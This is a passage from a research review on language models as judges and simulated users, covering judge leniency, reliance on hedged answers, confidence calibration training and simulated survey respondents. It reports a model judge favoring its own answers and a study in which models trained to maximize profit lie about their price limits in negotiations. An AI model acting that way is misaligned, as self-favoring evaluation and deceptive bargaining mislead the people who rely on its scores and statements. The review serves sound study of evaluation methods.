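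Noise in the human averages can also make a judge look more biased than it is. The judges' average verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras attributes this difference to model judges' known tendency to be swayed by length. But the human averages for verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even if people's underlying judgments had tracked length perfectly, the correlation would have been about 0.56. Correcting for this raises the human figure from 0.44 to about 0.79, so disagreement among people accounts for most of the apparent gap.

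Contreras also had the 25 models fill in a questionnaire about their own behavior. For responsiveness, their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, or 0.26 after correction for noise. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04) and appeared for only one of five traits, so it may not hold up. If it does, language models share some idea of a helpful answer that readers don't have, and checking a judge against other models' output would make the judge look better than it is.

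### Whether an answer is cautious enough

Judging whether an answer is appropriately cautious takes knowledge of the subject as well as attention to tone. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this with 50 medical conversations, removing the second half of the user's last message from each. A good answer would point out the gap, qualify its advice or ask a question. Four models answered all 50, and the same four judged the 200 answers. Two independent clinicians marked 50 of these answers without knowing which model had written them. Afrasyab, also a physician, marked the same 50.

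| Rater | Answers credited with handling the gap well | Difference from stricter clinician | Difference from more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 | +2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 | −4 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | +18 | – |
| Stricter clinician | 52% | – | −18 |

All four model judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician was also more lenient, by 18 points, a larger gap than Grok's. The two clinicians gave the same verdict on 37 of the 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.47 between the two clinicians and 0.55 between Grok and the stricter clinician. Grok therefore matched the stricter clinician at least as well as the other clinician did, and the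 results don't show that model judges in general are too lenient.

GPT-5.5 was the only judge that was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. It credited 17 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that this clinician credited. If the two had disagreed at random about borderline cases, their disagreements would have split more evenly.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem. All four credited the same 31 answers, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

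GPT-5.5 may also have favored its own answers, which would be an error that averaging can't remove. It credited 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges credited 70% of them on average. About 11 points of this difference remained after adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency. Judging alone, GPT-5.5 ranked itself second of the four models, but the full panel ranked it third. Across all four judges, the tendency to favor answers from their own company was statistically significant, but the figure for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance.

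The sample is small, and some of the test items were flawed. The 50 answers came from 33 prompts. Afrasyab found that 14 of the prompts were still answerable after the cut, and that seven asked for rewriting or administrative help, where caution was not relevant. These flaws probably don't explain the judges' leniency. On the 28 answers to clinical prompts with a real gap, the judges were 29 points more lenient than the majority of the three human raters, compared with 21 points on all 50. However, this comparison depends partly on Afrasyab's judgment, because Afrasyab was one of the raters and also chose the 28 answers.

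### Honesty when the judge knows the truth

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries as buyers and sellers. The judge, GPT-5.2, rated honesty from 0, for outright lies about one's own price limit, to 4, for helping the other side even at one's own expense. In one negotiation, the seller of a loaf of bread objected that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". The seller's true minimum was $1.32. The judge had access to this figure and gave the seller a 0.

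A shopper who didn't know the seller's minimum might well have thought the remark was honest. The judge knew the prices, so its score measures whether the seller told the truth rather than how honest the seller seemed. Even perfect agreement with human raters who also knew the prices would be no evidence that a judge can estimate perceived honesty.

The comparison with human ratings is too small to show whether language models can replace human judges, even for truthfulness. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations for honesty and for how readily each side believed the other. The researchers compared these ratings with those of three language models using Kendall's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on order. The correlation was 0.42 for Claude Fable 5, 0.19 for GLM 5.2 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

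With a single rater, we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed, so there is no noise ceiling. The correlations also mix honesty with credulity. Most importantly, Miceli-Barone and colleagues picked 15 of the 20 negotiations because the judges disagreed about them, including five where GPT-5.2 was at least two points away from both other judges. This choice lowers the judges' agreement with any human rater, and probably GPT-5.2's most of all. The three correlations therefore don't estimate how well the judges would do on ordinary negotiations, though the selection was a sensible way to investigate the disagreements.

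The study also compared GPT-5.2 with GLM 5.2 on all of the more than 10,000 negotiations it reports. The two judges ranked 16 experiments by average honesty in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.979). On single negotiations, Kendall's correlation between them was 0.64 for sellers' honesty and 0.50 for buyers'. The gap is partly due to the choice of measure, since Kendall's correlation tends to be lower than other rank correlations, but averaging also improves agreement, as it did for the 25 models. The close match between the rankings supports the study's finding that training a model to maximize its profit makes it less honest, unless both judges make the same mistakes.

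### Counting behaviors, then asking users

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having judges identify concrete behaviors instead of rating a broad impression, and then testing whether those behaviors affect people. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study how human a chatbot seems. Three judges labeled each message for 13 behaviors, including expressions of empathy and claims to have a body, emotions or a childhood. The researchers measured a fourteenth behavior, the use of words like "I" and "my", by counting those words.

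The researchers then prepared two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show these behaviors and one instructed to avoid them. The judges' labels confirmed that the versions differed as intended. Each of 1,101 people chatted with one version for 10 to 20 minutes and then rated how human-like it seemed. The version instructed to show the behaviors averaged 4.00 out of 5, and the other averaged 3.25. People who had used the first version were also more likely to write about the chatbot as if it were a person when they described it in their own words.

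This is better evidence than a correlation between two sets of ratings. The people never saw the judges' definitions and were reacting to their own conversations, so the result shows that what the judges detect makes a difference to users. But it holds only on average. A randomly chosen user of the high-scoring version gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other version about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

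The model judges' labels were more accurate for some behaviors than others. Ibrahim and colleagues had professional raters check 924 messages, with three people per message. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a message claimed a personal history, but only 56% of the time on whether it showed empathy. The judges' precision, the share of their labels that matched the human majority, was also lower for empathy, at 0.64 compared with 0.91 for personal history. For most behaviors, a judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. Concrete behaviors are easier to label than ones like empathy, which remain a matter of impression even with a written definition.

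The two versions were also extreme. The instructions for one said that it was sentient and had a body and personal relationships, while the other was not allowed to use "I". Judges who can tell such extremes apart may still be unable to rank ordinary chatbots, and the same applies to the explanations that Ghafouri and colleagues had rewritten to sound very assertive or unassertive. The study doesn't test this, because its four ordinary systems had similar profiles. All the behaviors also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

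Researchers could use the same design for perceived confidence. Judges would count hedges and unhedged claims, and people would use versions of a chatbot that score high, low and at several points in between.

### What people have heard about a model

In the medical and misinformation studies, the human raters didn't know which model had written the text. Chatbot users usually know which model they are using, and what they have heard about it affects their ratings.

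In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Everyone first read a page introducing the model, with a name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the people, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

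People who had read about a stronger model rated the intelligence of the model they were about to use at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who had read about a weaker one. They all then worked with the model on an image, a job-application message and a set of humorous acronyms. The gap in ratings narrowed afterwards but did not close. The quality of what people produced depended on the model they used, not the description they had read.

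Changes in people's impressions of the model were not significantly related to the quality of their work. The changes were related to whether the model had met people's expectations, but both measures were self-reported, so general satisfaction could have raised both. Morabito and colleagues measured impressions of usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, so the effect on perceived honesty or confidence could be larger or smaller.

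A judge that reads only an answer has no information about what users have heard about the model. If two chatbots give the same answer but one has a better reputation, the judge will score them alike, but users may rate them differently. Scoring more answers won't help, because a reputation shifts most users' ratings of a chatbot in the same direction. A judge that reads whole conversations might detect slight traces of these expectations, since people on the acronym task who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages than people who expected a weaker one.

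When a researcher wants to compare the wording of two chatbots, it helps that the judge ignores reputation, and human raters should not see the models' names either. Ignoring reputation is a drawback when predicting what users think of a chatbot, because they have information that the judge lacks. A researcher could add the description to the judge's prompt, but would then need human ratings to check that it shifts the judge's scores as much as it shifts people's.

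## Experiments on how people and simulated users act on confident answers

After judging how confident an answer sounds, a reader still has to decide whether to accept, check or reject it. Researchers call this decision "reliance". It depends on the answer's wording, but also on how serious a mistake would be, how much effort checking takes and what the reader already knows.

### From perceived confidence to a decision

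Suppose a reader gains g points by accepting a right answer, loses l points by accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for looking it up. Accepting makes sense when the reader thinks the answer is right with a probability above

l / (g + l)

If the gain from a right answer equals the loss from a mistake, this threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%. An answer given with "probably" can therefore be good enough to act on in a quiz but not when choosing the dose of a drug.

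Small errors in a judge's score can matter a lot when an answer is close to the level of confidence at which readers accept it. Suppose readers' impressions of an answer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each reader accepts the answer if it sounds at least 75 out of 100 sure to them. Then 31% of readers accept an answer that averages 70, and 50% accept one that averages 75. A judge that scores the first answer five points too high will therefore overpredict reliance by 19 percentage points. For an answer that averages 95, the same error changes the prediction by less than two percentage points.

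People's behavior can also differ when their ratings do not. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with a language model's answers. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score, a diagram of its reasoning steps, or colored highlights on individual words. All four groups reported about the same confidence in the answers, but people who saw the highlights agreed with the model more often than people who saw only the answers (73% compared with 67%). People who saw the diagram agreed about as often as the answers-only group, but they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. The study tested displays of uncertainty rather than wording, but a researcher who collected only the ratings would have missed both effects.

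### How sure readers are that an answer is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Yona and colleagues gave their judge almost the same definition of decisiveness. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible replies.

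The models' confidence was a much better guide to whether their answers were right than the readers' confidence was. Confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, 78% for GPT-4o, and between 59% and 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would give 50%.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This overestimate would have been smaller if readers had trusted the models as much on easier questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%.

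In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A model used to judge perceived confidence should therefore react to length about as much as people do. Tests on single sentences, like the benchmark of Tao and colleagues, can't show whether it does.

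Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Yet the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The matched wording helped them notice doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

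### Hedges when readers can check

A warning is more useful to readers who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers.

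| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence, and made people's final answers more accurate. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, as expected given how often the AI was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw only unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

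A larger drop in confidence ratings did not always come with a larger drop in agreement. In the first-person group, people's confidence ratings were 0.44 points lower for hedged answers than for plain ones, and their agreement was six percentage points lower. In the general group, confidence ratings fell by 0.30 points, but agreement fell by 14 percentage points. The difference between the groups may be due to chance. But if a judge had correctly scored the first-person hedge as more doubtful than the general one, its scores would not have shown that agreement fell more with the general hedge.

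Hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without them. The first-person group answered about 74% of the questions correctly when the AI's answer had no hedge, ten percentage points more than the group that never saw a hedge. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that hedging some answers makes people more careful with all of them, an effect that a judge scoring one answer at a time can't predict.

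Researchers also can't learn whether people would check an answer just by asking them. Participants reported using the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but according to the logs they clicked on links for only 31% to 35%. Some apparently counted reading the link titles as using them. A simulated user's statement that it would check a source has the same weakness, and there is no log to compare it with.

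### The same words in different contexts

In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied reliance with a game. Players saw a trivia question and the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself, so they couldn't check it against their own knowledge and had to go by the wording and the context. They then either relied on the agent or chose to look the answer up later. Relying gained points if the agent was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking it up scored zero. The points did not affect the players' pay.

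The phrases came from an earlier study by the same group, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which collected them from real models and measured how often people relied on each one. People relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" 0% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, and some phrases scored even higher. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", but this gap could easily be due to chance, because every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 decisions per phrase.

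Zhou and colleagues left plain answers out of the new game because people in the earlier study had rarely overridden them. Tao and colleagues' five raters gave one plain sentence an average confidence rating of only 78 out of 100. If that rating is typical, an answer can sound less than fully certain and still be accepted by almost everyone.

The researchers ran three experiments with 50 people each, changing the context in each one but keeping the phrases the same. In one, players met a confident agent, which mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" with very certain ones, and an unconfident agent, which mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the unconfident one. The gap reached 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's". People apparently judge a phrase against the agent's usual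 tone, so a moderate phrase seems more reliable from an agent that mostly sounds doubtful.

The same players rated the unconfident agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35), and far fewer wanted to play with it again (40%, compared with 74%). They held this lower opinion of the agent even though they relied more on its moderate statements.

Players' reliance on the agent also varied by subject. For moderate phrases, they relied on it for 58.5% of college mathematics questions but only 49.6% of law questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation.

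Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised the agent's perceived warmth by 33% on average, but reliance by only 1.7%. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between groups of players who differed in how competent they found the agent. People who rely on an agent more may also rate it higher for other reasons, so the 30% is not an effect of the greeting.

### Repeating the game with simulated users

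If language models could play this game as people do, researchers could test every new chatbot without recruiting anyone. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this idea in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, using the experiment on academic subjects. Their human baseline is the published table of 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects (college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law) and three classes of phrase. The original paper includes the 90 questions but not individual players' choices or the phrase that accompanied each question, so Wang and Hu had to reassign the phrases.

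Wang and Hu used two kinds of prompt. In one, the model saw the agent's subject label, the question, and the opening words of its answer, and had to reply with either "rely" or "look up". Four small models received this prompt, namely Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. In the other prompt, the model chose between options A and B, and Wang and Hu recorded the probability it gave to relying. They showed each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. This version used Qwen2.5 with 7, 32, and 72 billion parameters and Mistral Small.

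The first three numeric columns of the table show how often people and models relied on the agent, averaged over the five subjects. The last two show the average gap between each model and people, in percentage points, first for the 15 rates and then for the differences between subjects.

| Player | Certain phrases | Moderate phrases | Doubtful phrases | Error in rates | Error in subject differences |
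|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B), decisions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), decisions | 10.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 42.6 | 12.0 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions | 19.9% | 14.5% | 1.1% | 38.3 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, decisions | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% | 37.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), probabilities | 11.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 43.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B), probabilities | 32.1% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 35.5 | 20.0 |
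| Qwen2.5 (72B), probabilities | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small, probabilities | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 22.5 | 8.3 |

Overall, no model came close to the human rates of reliance. Most were far too cautious, while Phi-3.5-mini relied on the agent 77% of the time even when the agent's answer expressed uncertainty. Mistral Small, the best of them, matched people on doubtful phrases but relied on confident ones half as often as people did. A researcher who used it to estimate how many users would accept a confident falsehood would badly underestimate the number.

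Wang and Hu estimate that sampling error would give even a perfect simulation an average error of about 1.8 points in the rates, which is too small to explain the 22.5-point error of the best model, Mistral Small. Every other model did worse than guessing the overall human average of about 50% for all 15 rates, which would give an error of 27.2 points.

Some of the models still ranked the 15 rates well, with the largest Qwen model reaching a rank correlation of 0.87 with people. But a rule that simply predicts the human average for each class of phrase reaches 0.94, so the high correlation mostly shows that the model ranks "I'm certain" above "I'm not sure". The same rule misses the human rates by only 3.2 points on average. The comparison is unfair because the rule's averages come from the data it predicts. Still, the result suggests that measuring people's reliance on a few kinds of wording,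 and using a judge only to recognize the wording, could work better than simulating the decision.

The differences between subjects are a harder test, because people's reliance varied little from subject to subject. A rule that assumes no differences has an average error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give an error of 3.5 points. No model had a lower error than the rule. The smallest Qwen model tied with it only because it always chose to look the answer up, and so showed no differences between subjects. A low error on differences is therefore evidence of a good simulation only if the rates themselves are also about right.

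A simulation with the wrong rates could still be useful if it helped researchers choose which conditions to study with people. Eight of the 30 comparisons between subjects were clear enough in the human data to test this, and Qwen2.5 (7B) got the direction right in seven. This is weak evidence, because all eight compare mathematics or algebra with one of the humanities, so a model could do well just by favoring mathematical subjects. When Wang and Hu tried all 120 possible arrangements of the subject labels, 12 did at least as well.

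To test what affected the models' reliance, Wang and Hu paired every question with all five agent labels, so that a law question might come with a philosophy agent. For certain phrases, a label that matched the question raised reliance by 13 points for Mistral Small and 24 points for the largest Qwen model. Reliance also varied with the question. With the mathematics agent, the Qwen model relied on the answer for 55% of the mathematics questions and less than 1% of the law questions. Perhaps it relies more on answers to questions that are easy for it, but the study did not measure whether the models could answer the questions correctly themselves. People saw only matching labels, so nobody knows how they would react to a mismatch.

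Giving the models personalities did not reliably help. Wang and Hu wrote eight descriptions of users who differed in their familiarity with trivia, their habit of checking answers and their use of chatbots. With these descriptions, Phi-3.5-mini's error in the rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

Technical details affected the results too. Swapping options A and B moved individual rates by up to 25 points. The probability for the same prompt could also change, by as much as 21.5 points for one model, depending on which other prompts the computer processed with it.

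The study has limits, most of which Wang and Hu acknowledge. The models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results don't show how a leading model from 2026 would perform. The human baseline comes from a single experiment with 50 people, and the phrases may not accompany the same questions as in the original. The models also made each decision in a fresh conversation, whereas people played 90 rounds and could compare the agents. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier answers change how people treat later ones, so a better simulation would include that history. But in their experiment, history changed reliance by only five points on average, far less than the 44 points that separate Mistral Small from people on certain phrases.

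### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Other researchers use models to predict whether readers can spot a mistake. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define an answer's error verifiability as how well its explanation helps a reader judge whether the answer is right. They measured this with three small models as raters (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini) and checked the models' judgments against those of 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics questions. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one.

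The table compares the models' and students' verdicts using Cohen's kappa. The last column is a calculation from the published accuracies, explained below.

| What the models had | Models right | Students right | Kappa | Kappa expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, with time to reason | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| Answer and explanation | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | 0.43 |
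| Answer and explanation, with time to reason | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | 0.50 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that model raters approximate students when their abilities are similar. But two raters who are usually right will agree often even if they never make the same mistake for the same reason. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. If neither rater leans toward accepting or rejecting answers, and their errors are unrelated, a rater with accuracy a and another with accuracy b will have an expected kappa of

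(2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The observed values are close to this in every row. The largest excess, 0.07, is well within the margin of error for about 150 student judgments. So the agreement shows that students and models can both judge mathematics, but there is little sign that the models are misled by the same explanations as the students. To stand in for readers, a model would have to make the same mistakes they do, as well as the same correct judgments.

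The near-zero agreement in the first row is also partly due to how the researchers chose the 40 answers. They selected them so that models judging without an explanation or time to reason would be wrong on about half. This makes the improvement in the second row look larger than it would on ordinary questions.

Zhu and colleagues rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain and found that this barely helped the model raters detect errors, with gains typically below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. The two studies used different questions and answering models, so their results don't contradict each other. But a hedge is of little use to raters that can work out the answer themselves, while readers who can't may depend on it.

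### Training a model on a simulated listener

Errors in a simulated reader do more damage when researchers train a model on its reactions. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to sound confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, a speaker model wrote ten answers, and a listener model estimated how likely it was to accept each one. The researchers then compared the answers in pairs, ranking accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers highest, rejected right answers lower, and accepted wrong answers lowest. Training made the better answer in each pair more likely.

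The listener was supposed to judge answers only by how confident they sounded, but its own knowledge still influenced its judgments. Belem and colleagues found the same problem in models that rated uncertainty phrases. Here it can teach the speaker the opposite of what was intended. If the speaker gives a wrong answer in firm language, the listener may reject it because it conflicts with the listener's own knowledge. The training counts this as a success and rewards the firm wording, although a person who didn't know the answer would have believed it.

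Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced each mention of the answer with a placeholder, so the listener had to focus on the phrasing. This is sensible, but an explanation can still give the answer away, for example by describing it as the capital of France.

The researchers also tested the trained model on people, which few studies of this kind do. Five Mechanical Turk workers accepted or rejected answers that Mistral 7B gave to 100 questions before and after training. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the workers already knew.

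| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the comparison version. Both versions gave 37 right answers, so the improvement came from how the trained model expressed itself, not from better knowledge. The test did not include a version trained only to be correct, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the listener.

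The simulated listener predicted one part of this result better than the other. The share of accepted answers that were right rose from 56% to 69% in the simulation and from 49% to 64% among people. But the share of right answers that were accepted fell from 76% to 55% in the simulation, and only from 84% to 81% among people. Part of that difference may be chance, since there were 37 right answers per version. With only the simulation, a developer would have thought that the training made the model's correct answers much less convincing.

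The trained model also picked up habits that the simulation did not penalize, since the listener only had to accept or reject each answer. It added more detail to its correct answers and sometimes gave them an overbearing tone. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a person might also accept this answer but not want to work with the model again.

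## Studies of simulated survey respondents and the variety they miss

Since 2022, social scientists have compared language models with human participants in opinion polls, psychology experiments, workplace questionnaires and market research, a far wider range of questions than the few studies of simulated readers cover. A panel of simulated readers is also a kind of survey, with one question about how confident a text sounds, so it could easily have the same faults as other simulated surveys.

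### The first silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2022) introduced a method they called silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of Americans, covering traits such as race, gender, age and party, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. They reasoned that a language model contains many biases, and that a description can bring out the ones that fit a particular group. They called how closely the answers match the patterns in a real population algorithmic fidelity, and GPT-3 reproduced attitude patterns from American surveys.

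Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated whole experiments in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They varied the participants by changing only the name and title in the prompt, such as "Ms. Olson". The larger models reproduced the results of three classic studies: the Ultimatum Game, in which people often reject unfair offers of money; a test of sentences that seem ungrammatical at first; and Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. Aher and colleagues wrote new sentences and a new obedience scenario so that a model couldn't just recite published results. A fourth study, on numerical estimates, revealed the first well-documented distortion, which was that simulated people knew more than real people do.

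### Predicting the results of experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports the most favourable large test. It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond to each version of the material, and the difference between the simulated responses to each version gave a predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as strongly as human forecasters' predictions did.

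The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that were neither published nor posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the success. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

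The predicted effects were systematically too large, an error that a correlation doesn't measure. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, says they were about twice the real size. An experiment needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large, so a researcher who planned a study from these predictions would recruit about a quarter of the people required.

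*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reports a more mixed result. GPT-4 played the participants in 154 experiments from 50 randomly selected articles in psychology and management journals. It produced a significant effect in the right direction for 76% of the 417 significant main effects, but for only 47% of 83 interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Where the original study had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a later version with 156 studies and more than one model, in which models reproduced up to 81% of main effects and produced significant effects for up to 83% of null results.

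The 76% and 71.6% figures are not exactly comparable, because only the first requires the effect to be in the right direction. Still, they are so close that a significant result from GPT-4 is weak evidence that people would show the effect at all.

Some of the original null results may have been real effects that the studies were too small to detect. The simulated samples were 1.5 times as large as the originals, and the simulated effects were 1.43 times as large on average. Together, these increases would multiply a test statistic by about 1.75 (1.43 × √1.5), enough to turn a p-value of 0.23 into 0.04. But if the original p-values were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, only about a fifth of the null results would become significant this way. Unless most of the original results narrowly missed significance, GPT-4's responses must have been affected by many differences that people ignored.

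The two studies are compatible, since a model that exaggerates every effect can still rank effects well. For perceived confidence, this suggests that simulated readers may be useful for choosing which phrasings to test on people, but not for deciding whether a change in wording makes any difference. Whether a hedge affects experts less than beginners is a question about an interaction, and GPT-4 reproduced interactions less than half the time.

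### Simulating particular people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used AI-led interviews of about two hours each with 1,052 Americans, instead of describing people by a few traits. The participants also completed surveys, five economic games and five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each person from different amounts of information. The table shows how often it chose the person's own answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll.

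| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for reporting that its simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the current numbers (59.3 / 79.5). A fairer measure sets the accuracy of the most common answer at 0% and that of people's repeated answers at 100%. On this scale, simulations score 5% when based on demographic profiles, 50% when based on interviews, and 67% when based on interviews and surveys together.

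The interviews therefore added information about individuals that was almost entirely missing from the demographic profiles. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports the same weakness in profiles with four other models. No model predicted American attitudes better than a lookup table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best baseline of this kind.

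Park and colleagues also measured how far the simulated sample as a whole differed from the real one, and found clear evidence of most of the distortions other researchers had reported.

| Measure | Demographic profile | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two survey answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
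| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The last row is the least certain because it is the median of only five experiments, one of which had almost no effect on people. A narrow spread makes standardised effects larger, since researchers divide the difference between two groups by the spread within them. But a spread of 0.70 would make effects only 1.4 times as large, so most of the exaggeration must come from simulated people reacting too strongly to the treatment.

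### Too little spread

Simulated survey respondents can match the average human answer but vary too little from one another. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that an influential 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues found this, and that regressions on the simulated answers gave different results from regressions on human answers.

Language models can come close to people's average answer and still get the distribution of answers wrong. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 Korean experiment about buying instant noodles, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. Several models came reasonably close to the average number of packs people would buy under each of 12 promotions. The researchers also compared the full range of answers by calculating how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to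 move to match the human ones. The best model was off by 1.47 packs. A baseline that ignored the promotions and used the overall distribution of human answers every time was off by only 0.64 packs.

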